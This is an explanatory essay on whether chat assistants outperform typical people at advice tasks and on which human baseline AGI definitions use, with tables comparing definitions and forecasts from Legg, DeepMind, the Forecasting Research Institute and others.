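# Can chat assistants outdo the typical person, and which human must an AI match to count as AGI?

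## The two questions and the words they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at some stated human level. People mostly disagree about whether that level should be the typical person, a person in the top tenth, or the best human at each task. A separate argument is about whether chat assistants already in daily use, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, give better advice than typical people when someone asks about a rash, an eviction letter or a business plan. Public claims about AGI often mix the two arguments, although the first is about the meaning of a term and the second is about facts.

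### What fits in a conversation

A chat assistant is a language model that people converse with by text or speech. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word in a passage. George Musser (2026) explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that doing this well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, which is why one program can discuss both fevers and leases.

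A chat-delivered task is a task whose whole input and output can pass through a conversation. Suppose a parent types that a two-year-old has had a fever since morning and now has a rash, and asks whether to see a doctor tonight. The parent can describe the symptoms in a few sentences, and an assistant can give a useful answer about urgency in a few more. The physical examination can't take place in the chat, however. A doctor can press on the rash to see whether it fades, but an assistant can only ask the parent to do it and report back, so the accuracy of that report limits its advice.

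An assistant can likewise do only part of a legal task. A tenant might paste in a letter from her landlord telling her to leave within two months and ask whether she has to go. The assistant can explain her rights and draft a reply to the landlord, but it cannot speak for her at a court hearing. A café owner might give a year's takings and ask whether to open a second shop. The assistant can check the sums, point out forgotten costs and write a two-page plan, but it cannot stand outside the vacant premises counting passers-by or run the shop for a year to find out whether the plan was good.

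Advice, explanations and short documents can be delivered through chat, but most jobs combine such work with many other tasks. An assistant could give better written advice than a typical doctor and still be unable to do a large part of a doctor's job.

### One question of fact, one of meaning

The empirical claim is that assistants already advise better than typical people on chat-delivered tasks. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, made a similar case early on in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, when GPT-4 was the leading model. He cited a finding that GPT-4 helped people rethink a distressing situation better than 85% of humans did, AI-generated start-up ideas that outside judges preferred to those of trained business students, and a medical model from Google that beat primary care doctors on 28 of 32 measures in text consultations with actors playing patients.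 These results are old and come from old models. They also compare AI with different groups (humans in general, business students and doctors), so they don't amount to a single claim about typical people.

"Advise better" is ambiguous too. It can mean that a judge rates the assistant's answer above a person's, or that people act better after reading it. The first can be true without the second, because the person asking may misread the answer, ignore it or have left out a fact that mattered, so the two claims need different experiments.

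The definitional question is which human an AI must match before the word AGI applies. Three candidates recur:

- the typical person;
- the 90th percentile, meaning a level that beats nine people in ten (the top-decile bar);
- the best person at each task, who may be a different person for every task (the best-human bar).

Slogans about AGI tend to leave unclear which human the AI must match. The LessWrong essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* discusses the common requirement that AGI be able to do anything a human can do on a computer. Nobody meets this requirement, although it sounds like a description of ordinary human ability. People vary so much that meeting it would mean combining the best abilities of everyone.

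Evidence about how well assistants perform would not settle which human an AI must match to count as AGI. Suppose researchers showed beyond doubt that assistants give better medical, legal and business advice than the typical adult. Someone who thinks AGI must match the best humans could accept every figure and still deny that AGI had arrived. Someone who thinks it need only match the typical person could also deny it, because the definition covers a wide range of tasks beyond advice, and AI systems are far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. Likewise, agreeing that AGI means matching the typical person would not show whether assistants give good advice about evictions.

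*2022 was the year AGI arrived*, another online essay, is an early example of treating the two questions as one. Its evidence was that AI had passed the average human, for instance by scoring in the 52nd percentile on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, though it scored slightly below average on an IQ test. The essay's conclusion also requires that the average human is the right bar for AGI and that tests like these stand in for cognitive work in general, and the scores support neither premise. The comparison group is also doubtful, since SAT takers are mostly American teenagers.

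The same thing still happens with much stronger systems. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current language models already are AGI. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they reason that no human knows everything or can do every task, so a fair standard cannot demand it of a machine. They also deny that a body is necessary, and point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Anyone who accepts that argument will not count a chat assistant's inability to examine a patient as a lack of intelligence. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made the term AGI popular, uses a different standard. He told Musser that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does nothing he could not do himself, though it works faster. But Goertzel is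 a veteran AI researcher, and Astra can do things that most people cannot.

Measurement alone will not end this disagreement. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of AGI definitions, found no agreed definition and argued that many definitions present choices based on values as if they were technical. The choice of which human to compare an AI with looks like a clear example.

### Where the term came from

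The history helps explain why the level is missing. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples ranged from organizing a mine or a factory to piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. These are jobs for trained people, so he probably had in mind someone closer to a competent practitioner than to a random adult, though he did not say so.

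Few people noticed, and the term spread by another route. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper Legg co-wrote, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) date the proposal to 2001 and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's work.

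The book's definition covers systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were built. It doesn't compare these systems with humans. Goertzel still seems comfortable with that, as he told Musser that the human level "is an arbitrary point." Musser makes a related distinction between generality and level of intelligence. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Later writers who wanted a test for AGI had to add a level themselves. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, for instance, compares systems with skilled adults.

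### One answer, ranked three ways

Once someone picks a human level, percentiles are the usual way to state it. A percentile is the share of a group that a score beats, and the group is the reference population:

percentile = 100 × (people who scored lower) ÷ (people in the reference population)

The median is the score of the person in the middle when everyone is ranked from lowest to highest. Beating the median means passing the 50th percentile. The median differs from the average, which a few very high scorers can pull upwards.

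Suppose the tenant with the letter lives in England and received it in July 2026. A good answer depends on the Renters' Rights Act, which took effect that May. An assistant writes a reply, and an examiner gives it 60 out of 100 for accuracy and practical use. The examiner then marks answers to the same question from 1,000 adults, 200 law graduates and 50 housing lawyers. All the numbers here are invented.

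| Reference population | People | Scored below 60 | Percentile of the assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1,000 | 930 | 93rd |
| Law graduates | 200 | 116 | 58th |
| Housing lawyers | 50 | 7 | 14th |

Every row has the same answer with the same mark. That answer clears the top-decile bar against all adults, only the median against law graduates, and neither against housing lawyers. A headline could truthfully report either that AI beats 93% of people at housing law or that it would rank near the bottom of a housing law practice.

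Choosing a different population hardly changes the best-human bar. The adult who would write the best answer in the whole country is almost certainly a housing lawyer, so the best of all adults and the best of the lawyers are probably the same person. The choice of population therefore matters far more when comparing AI with the typical person than when comparing it with the best.

The invented figure for all adults is plausible. *Do tenants even know about the Renters Rights Act?* (Landlord Today, 2026) reports a survey of a representative sample of more than 2,000 private tenants in England, the people the Act protects. Just before the Act took effect, 69% had either never heard of it or were unsure what it meant, so the median renter that spring could not have explained the law. The survey measured awareness and did not test anyone's advice, and awareness may well have risen since.

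An older paper, *Wrong about rights* (Pleasence, Balmer and Denvir, 2017), found much the same across a wider field. It used a survey of adults in England and Wales from 2010 to 2012 and reported a "substantial deficit" in people's understanding of their rights. Participants read invented cases on housing, employment and consumer law and answered six factual questions about each, according to a summary by one of the researchers (Ulster University, *Wrong about rights*).

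### Which typical person

"The typical person" here means the median member of the stated population or, if none is stated, an adult without training in the field. People arguing about AI use the term for both a random adult and the median member of a profession, which are very different baselines. Professionals go through selection and years of training, so the median professional ranks far above most adults at the profession's tasks.

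Studies of medical triage have measured the gap. *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models* (Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues, 2024) tested three leading models of the time on 48 short written patient cases from an earlier study. For each case, the model had to judge whether the patient needed care within a day or could wait. The earlier study had given the cases to 5,000 lay people, who could search the internet but not use language models, and to 21 primary care doctors. Lay people chose correctly 74.1% of the time and doctors 91.3%. GPT-3, an older model, scored 71%, about the same as the lay people. The three newer models together scored 92.4%, level with the doctors.

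On these cases, GPT-3 had already roughly matched one typical person but fell well short of another. With 48 cases, one case is worth about two points, so the newer models' one-point lead over the doctors isn't meaningful. Guessing would be right about half the time, because there were only two categories. The figures are also group averages. The 5,000 lay people gave about one answer each, so they have no individual scores that could place a model at a percentile among them. They also had a search engine, which surely raised their baseline, so a typical person answering from memory would be easier to beat.

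The median professional is not always a demanding standard. Gwern's *Ordinary Incompetence* collects writing from chess, management, programming and other fields to support the view that most people who do a task, even for years, still make basic errors that coaching could fix. If that is right, matching the typical practitioner is a weaker achievement than it seems, though the collection is a reading list and does not measure competence in any one profession.

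Some researchers choose a baseline between the random adult and the professional. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, reasoning that real-world tasks draw on knowledge people usually gain through schooling. *A Definition of AGI* compares AI with a "well-educated adult". Both baselines are higher than one drawn from all adults, but still far below a housing lawyer's performance on a question about housing law.

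The useful baseline depends on what the comparison is for. Cuts to legal aid in England and Wales have left many people to deal with legal problems without a lawyer. A tenant in that position can ask the assistant or rely on what she and her friends can work out, perhaps with a search engine, so she needs to know how the assistant compares with untrained adults. A law firm considering letting an assistant answer its clients needs to know how it compares with housing lawyers.

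## Definitions of AGI, sorted by the human they compare with

The tenant and the law firm can each choose the comparison that suits them, but someone who defines AGI has to choose one for everybody. They must decide which human the AI has to match, at which tasks, and at what share of those tasks. Most arguments about AGI are about which human to use, but the tasks and the share can matter just as much. A definition that requires ordinary ability at every task may be harder to satisfy than one that requires expert ability at most tasks.

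### The typical person

Shane Legg, who suggested the term to Goertzel, co-founded Google DeepMind and is its chief AGI scientist. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that by AGI he means a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, possibly more. By 2025, when the mathematician Hannah Fry interviewed him for *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, he sometimes called this "minimal AGI" because he had added higher levels. He argued that an AI below this level would still fail at things we expect of people, and that many humans could not meet a much higher bar.

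The word "typically" limits which tasks count as well as how well an AI must do them. Most people cannot draft a lease, so an AI that drafts one badly can still meet the definition. Legg said the systems of late 2025 fell short on ordinary tasks. These systems spoke some 150 languages but were unreliable at judging which of two cars in a picture was larger when one was further away, or at counting the lines that met at one point of a network diagram. They were also poor at learning new skills over a long period, as people must when they start a job.

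Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. First, researchers would give the AI a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which they know how people typically perform. A single failure would rule the AI out. If it passed, a team with access to the system's internals would spend a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't. If the team found none, Legg would consider the system AGI for practical purposes.

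This definition requires only modest ability, but on every ordinary task. An AI that outdid professors in every subject would still fall short if the team found one such task it couldn't do. The result also depends on the team, since a larger or more inventive one will find gaps that another misses.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has compared AGI to a median human whom you could hire as a co-worker. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023) noted criticism of this idea. Altman's level sounds like Legg's, but employers don't hire at random, so Altman's median human may be the median of the people who hold the job. His remark also doesn't specify which job he has in mind or how much of it the AI must be able to do.

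### The well-educated adult

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, set a somewhat higher standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They score systems against this standard using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people many different tests and grouping the tests on which the same people tended to do well.

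Hendrycks and his co-authors take ten broad abilities from the theory and adapt the kinds of tests that psychologists use on people. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
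| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The totals are shares of the available points, not percentiles, so GPT-5's 57% does not mean that it beat 57% of educated adults. As with Legg's test, excellence in one ability cannot make up for a gap in another. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proved new theorems would gain nothing there. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a model that was perfect at nine but could not store new memories would score 90% and would not be AGI.

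"A Definition of AGI" sets its standard at abilities that well-educated people frequently have, not the pooled knowledge of all such people. Its sample questions on general knowledge range from what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete to the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Plenty of graduates could answer one of the last two, but probably few could answer both. A perfect score may therefore be beyond the typical graduate, even if no single question is.

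In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% describes a model that was then a year old. The score is also not a forecast about jobs, because the definition deliberately leaves out physical skill and specialized know-how with economic value.

### The top tenth of professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting). For its spring 2026 survey it needed a definition precise enough to forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

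- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks of that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition sets the bar at the top decile of professionals. To meet it in housing law, a system would have to beat nine out of ten housing lawyers at nine out of ten of their desk tasks. It would also have to do this for translators, actuaries, architects and everyone else who works mainly with information, and falling short in one occupation would disqualify it. If a lawyer's time costs £100 an hour, the system may cost up to £500 to do an hour of the lawyer's work. The institute fixes human performance at its 2025 level so that the target doesn't rise as professionals get better with AI's help.

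A footnote to the same post instead describes the bar as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would be close to the best-human bar. A panellist using the footnote's definition would presumably give a later date than one using the 90th percentile.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, uses a similar definition without a percentile. In its short briefing *AGI*, a system qualifies if it can do almost all desk work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last months. The length of the projects matters because a system could beat most lawyers at every separate task of an hour or two and still be unable to run a case.

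### The best people

Legg's next level after minimal AGI is full AGI, which covers everything human minds have shown they can do, such as inventing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. He separates the two levels because an AI could do everything typical people do while its builders still lacked some ingredient of extraordinary thought. The level beyond full AGI is artificial superintelligence (ASI). Legg told Fry that every definition of ASI he had tried had some significant problem.

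Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, a summary of a September 2026 *Financial Times* article. The definition does not specify whose brain. Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, takes it to mean the most capable people, and has given Einstein's discovery of relativity as the kind of feat an AGI should be capable of. His AGI is therefore roughly what his co-founder Legg calls full AGI.

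Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and writing. No Nobel Prize winner comes close to that, since a chemistry laureate is usually an amateur at most other sciences and an ordinary reader of novels. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a milestone for an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Amodei allows more exceptions, but both definitions compare the AI with a different top human in each field.

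Some people now set a standard that no individual could meet. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian article on an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, describes ASI as a system that consistently outperforms large groups of specialists on tasks that take people years, so the comparison is with something like a research institute.

### Definitions that leave the human open

OpenAI's 2018 charter gives a widely quoted definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It specifies the kind of work and, loosely, how much of it, but not which humans the systems must outperform. It also requires high autonomy, which is separate from how well a system performs, so an assistant that only answers questions would not qualify, however good its answers were.

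Critics have mostly objected to the economic part. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose own scheme comes next, argue that artistic creativity or emotional intelligence may have no clear price. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) dispute that economic value should set the aims of AI research at all. They also warn that a familiar word makes people think they agree on what it means.

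AI Impacts, a research group, used another open definition in its 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers about the future. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (AI Impacts 2014, since updated). It told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

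"Every task" is a demanding condition, whichever workers the AI is compared with. It includes physical work, so a system that could do every desk job but no plumbing would not qualify. AI Impacts also points out that a machine at least as good as a human at each skill would in practice be far better at many of them, so the first "human-level" AI might look very superhuman. It also imagines a machine that replaces every hairdresser because it is so cheap, although its haircuts are slightly worse. That machine would still not meet the requirement to do the work "better and more cheaply" than humans.

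Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, replaces the human with a list of tests. It has two long-running questions that date from 2020. For "weakly general AI", one system must do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in conversation, at the standard of an old competition called the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences that take common sense to interpret;
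- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT;
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

The "first general AI system" must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to unmask it. It must also average 90% on a large set of exam questions, solve 90% of a set of programming problems from job interviews, and assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions. Only the SAT condition contains a percentile. Few people could meet all the conditions for the general system, and no chat assistant could, because none can assemble the model car.

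Some definitions don't compare AI with humans. METR notes one that sets the threshold for AGI at $100 billion in profits and another that sets it at 10% annual growth of the world economy. An AI could in principle meet the profit target with one very lucrative skill.

### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2024), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues examined nine earlier definitions of AGI. They concluded that a good definition should cover what a system can do, not how it does it, and should count capabilities whether or not anyone has put them to use. They then proposed a scale instead of a single threshold.

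The scale has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks at which it reaches a given performance. A general system must cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Below the five levels is a "No AI" level for things like calculators.

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
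|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The Go program AlphaGo | None |
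| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

A general system at level 2 is a Competent AGI, one at level 3 is an Expert AGI, and so on up to level 5, which is ASI.

#### Only skilled adults count

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues give the example of writing in English, where the comparison is with adults who are literate and fluent in English. An AI therefore can't reach these levels in French writing just by outperforming people who don't speak French.

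It also means the reference population changes with the task. For English prose, it includes most adults in Britain. For a question about eviction, it might be only housing lawyers, or anyone who has ever advised a tenant. The paper has no rule for deciding how much training makes someone skilled. The invented reply to the tenant beat nearly all adults, but it would not even rate as Competent if compared only with housing lawyers.

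The gap between level 1 (Emerging) and level 2 is therefore wide. A system that gives much better legal information than any untrained person, but somewhat worse than the median lawyer, belongs at Emerging along with systems that barely match the untrained person.

#### "Most" tasks, and no percentage

A general system gets its level from the minimum performance it reaches over most tasks. A Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, and may be Expert or Superhuman at some. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of September 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated them Emerging AGI overall. That judgement is three years old, and chatbots have since become much better at mathematics in particular.

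"Levels of AGI" doesn't specify how many tasks count as "most". It mentions passing 90% of a benchmark only as an example of a possible rule. It suggests the right figure will be very high but probably not 100%, since individual people are also inconsistent and we still call them generally intelligent. The paper leaves the number as an open research question and doesn't propose a benchmark, so nobody can yet calculate a system's level.

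The reluctance is reasonable, but the paper's wording is inconsistent. In one place, a system qualifies if it passes the majority of a future benchmark, which could mean 51%. In another, the share should be very high. The paper also says that to show a system is *not* an AGI at a given level, it is enough to identify tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot adequately perform. Read strictly, that last rule is Legg's own test and allows no exceptions.

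Suppose a system beats the median skilled adult at 970 of 1,000 tasks but can't tell which of two cars in a photograph is larger. It is a Competent AGI under the rule of most tasks, but not even a minimal AGI under Legg's test. Suppose another system can do everything an ordinary adult can, but is no better than an untrained person at the specialist tasks that make up most of the 1,000. It passes Legg's test but rates only as Emerging under the rule of most tasks. The two standards can therefore rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders, although Legg helped create both.

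#### Where other definitions fall

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGIs because they could discuss almost any topic and handle many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues classify this as Emerging AGI on their scale. They agree that generality is crucial but also want a measure of performance, since a model that can write code and do sums, but not reliably, does not yet perform well enough.

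They call Competent AGI the best catch-all for many existing definitions. They put three there:

- Legg's, as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks people can typically do;
- that of the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, as an AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human;
- "artificial capable intelligence", from Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, meaning systems that can carry out complex tasks with many steps in the real world.

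Suleyman's test fits awkwardly here. He proposes giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it can turn the money into $1 million within several months. Legg remarked in the Google DeepMind interview that a lot of people would struggle with that, and the median skilled adult surely would. The test belongs in this group only for its general idea of using long practical tasks.

Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter much higher, at Exceptional AGI, the 99th percentile. They describe it as a threshold of labour replacement and give no further argument for the placement. Presumably they think a system must beat nearly everyone in a trade before it "outperforms humans" at it. But a firm that replaces a worker needs something better than that worker, who is on average near the median, and Morris and colleagues themselves expect more and more industries to start replacing people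 with machines at the Expert level. The charter's wording would fit anywhere from Competent to Exceptional, depending on which humans OpenAI meant.

Put side by side, the definitions differ in all three parts:

| Definition | Date | Which human | Which tasks | What share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, minimal AGI | 2023 | People in general | Cognitive tasks people typically manage | All that testers can find |
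| Altman, co-worker | By 2023 | The median human | Not stated | Not stated |
| *A Definition of AGI* | 2025 | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | All |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | 2023 | The median skilled adult | Non-physical tasks | "Most" |
| Morris and colleagues, Expert AGI | 2023 | The 90th-percentile skilled adult | Non-physical tasks | "Most" |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | The 90th-percentile professional | Useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | At least 90% |
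| METR | Undated | An expert | Non-physical work, including projects of months | The vast majority |
| Legg, full AGI | 2025 | The most extraordinary people | Everything human minds can do | All |
| Google DeepMind, as Hassabis reads it | 2026 | The best minds | Cognitive capabilities of the brain | All |
| Amodei, powerful AI | 2024 | A Nobel Prize winner | Intellectual fields | Most |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | Top experts | Cognitive tasks | Virtually all |
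| OpenAI charter | 2018 | "Humans" | Economically valuable work | Most |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | "Human workers" | All tasks, physical ones included | All |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 2020 | The 75th-percentile student, in one test of four | Four tests | All four |
| Metaculus, general AI | 2020 | None stated | Four tests, one of them physical | All four |

### What the bar does to forecasts

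Legg told Fry that when someone's date for AGI differs from his by 10 or 15 years, he often finds that they define it differently, and he sometimes agrees with what they expect to happen. The latest forecasts roughly fit this pattern, with later dates for more demanding definitions.

| Bar | Who forecast | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Legg | November 2026 | 65% by 2028 |
| Weakly general AI | About 1,800 Metaculus users | July 2026 | Median August 2028 |
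| AGI as Hassabis reads it | Hassabis | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
| First general AI system | About 1,900 Metaculus users | July 2026 | Median October 2032 |
| 90th-percentile professional | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| 90th-percentile professional | Experts | April–May 2026 | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

In 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, IBTimes UK recounts. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with that figure for minimal AGI, according to CNA. He also thought it was premature to announce that AGI had arrived, as executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had done. Two months later, Inc. Russia reported that he had raised his estimate to 65%.

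The increase came amid a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof had passed independent technical checks, but the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet officially recognized it. Such feats belong to full AGI in Legg's scheme. They are weak evidence about whether a system still makes mistakes like the one with the two cars in the picture, and minimal AGI depends on avoiding such mistakes.

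The human in the definition does not account for all of the more than 20 years between Legg's 2028 and the experts' 2050. The tasks also differ, since the Forecasting Research Institute requires success in every desk occupation, at a limited cost. The events differ too, because Legg's AGI arrives when testers can no longer find a gap, whereas the institute's panel forecast when more than half of its members would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be much later. The panel's median years, including 2050, also assume that this agreement comes before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone who held both median views would put the chance by 2050 at 80% × 50% = 40%. Interpolation between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065 puts that person's chance at 50% in about 2057.

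The forecasters also differ. Legg is one man with a career invested in AGI. Metaculus users choose to take part, and the institute's panel mixes computer scientists and industry staff with economists and policy researchers. The panel may underestimate the pace of AI progress. Its median expert forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

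The effect of the bar is easier to see when the same person gives dates for two bars. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that in December 2025 Legg expected minimal AGI, which matches the typical person, in roughly two years. He expected full AGI, which matches the most extraordinary people, three to six years after that. Forecasts for the two Metaculus questions are about four years apart, although the harder question also involves a robot and the forecasters are not all the same people. If those gaps are any guide, the choice of human explains less than half of the gap between 2028 and 2050.

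The age of a forecast can matter about as much. In December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His October estimate of 2028 or 2029 is one to seven years earlier than his December estimate, though he announced no change in what he means by AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in the spring, before most of that shift.

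## The dispute over which human should set the bar

The choice of human can move a forecast by years, and it can also decide whether AGI is already here. People who say it is here often start from chat assistants. With the steps written out, their argument runs:

1. Advice, explanations and short documents cover a broad range of cognitive tasks.
2. Typical people do these tasks badly.
3. Chat assistants do them better.
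4. General intelligence requires only typical human performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks.
5. Therefore AGI exists.

The claims that people do badly and that assistants do better are empirical, and researchers can test them by having experts grade answers from both. The claim that typical performance is enough is a matter of definition, so no experiment could refute it. The opening claim about breadth is partly empirical and partly a matter of definition. Anyone can list the subjects people bring to an assistant, but only a definition can settle whether that list is broad enough to count as general.

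If assistants beat typical people, the conclusion is the same whether those people did well or badly. Weak human answers only make people easier to beat. For example, most renters in England knew little or nothing about the Renters' Rights Act when it took effect, so an assistant that explains it better than the median renter has cleared a low bar.

The argument also has a gap, because its conclusion follows only if "a broad range" means the same thing in the first and fourth steps. Legg accepts the typical person as the bar but not the conclusion, because he takes the range to be everything people typically do with their minds.

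### Why ordinary people might be enough

The LessWrong essay against definitions that exclude most humans gives a reason to accept the typical-person bar. People are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that almost all of them fail is flawed. The essay suggests that people often set a bar that high by accident, then conclude that AGI is far off because current models are nowhere near it.

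The author distinguishes three grades of AGI and does not conclude that all three exist. "Baby AGI" can solve new problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average, and the author thought it existed by 2025. "Weak AGI" reasons as well as the average person but may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to keep learning. "Strong AGI" can do everything the average person can do on a computer. An assistant that gives excellent advice about evictions could be weak AGI and still fall short of strong AGI.

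One commenter reversed the essay's title, saying that a definition sucks if it *includes* most humans. The commenter argued that everything interesting humanity does depends on abilities most people lack, as do the dangers that made AGI worth discussing. For 15 years before language models, people used "AGI" to mean something with those abilities. The author replied that writers who predict catastrophe usually have superintelligence in mind, and that a muddled term's age is little reason to keep using it.

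The early history doesn't support the commenter much. The systems Gubrud described in 1997 had to run factories and plan battles, which most people can't do, but Goertzel and Pennachin's book did not compare its systems with humans at all. A better answer on the dangers than the author's is that one typical person has little effect on the world, but software that could do everything a typical person does could run as millions of cheap copies, which might have extraordinary consequences. This answer works only for a system that can do whole jobs, so it doesn't help anyone arguing from good chat answers alone.

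Another commenter proposed comparing AI with the median human after a month of training in the task, a bar between the typical person and the expert. The commenter pointed out that most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, but we would still expect an AGI to play a passable game. The author liked a version in which the AI gets the same training as the person if it needs it.

Comparing assistants with adults who have had time to study would remove much of the assistants' advantage. An adult who had studied housing law for a month would answer a tenant's question about her landlord's letter far better than an untrained one. Evidence that assistants beat untrained adults would not show that they beat trained ones.

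### The exchange in *Nature*

In 2023, when models were much weaker, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared that AGI had arrived. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks made a fuller case in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. As quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do.

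They then assess models against three tiers of evidence, which Johnson describes. The first, roughly the level of a Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The four think that leading models have reached the first two tiers and that general intelligence doesn't require the third, since few humans reach it either.

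Chen summed up their conclusion for the university: if individual humans have general intelligence, current models do too. This sets the bar below the typical person. People generally accept that an adult at the 20th percentile has general intelligence, so by the same reasoning a model at that level would too, if it could do as wide a range of things. The argument therefore depends mostly on range, and critics have focused on that.

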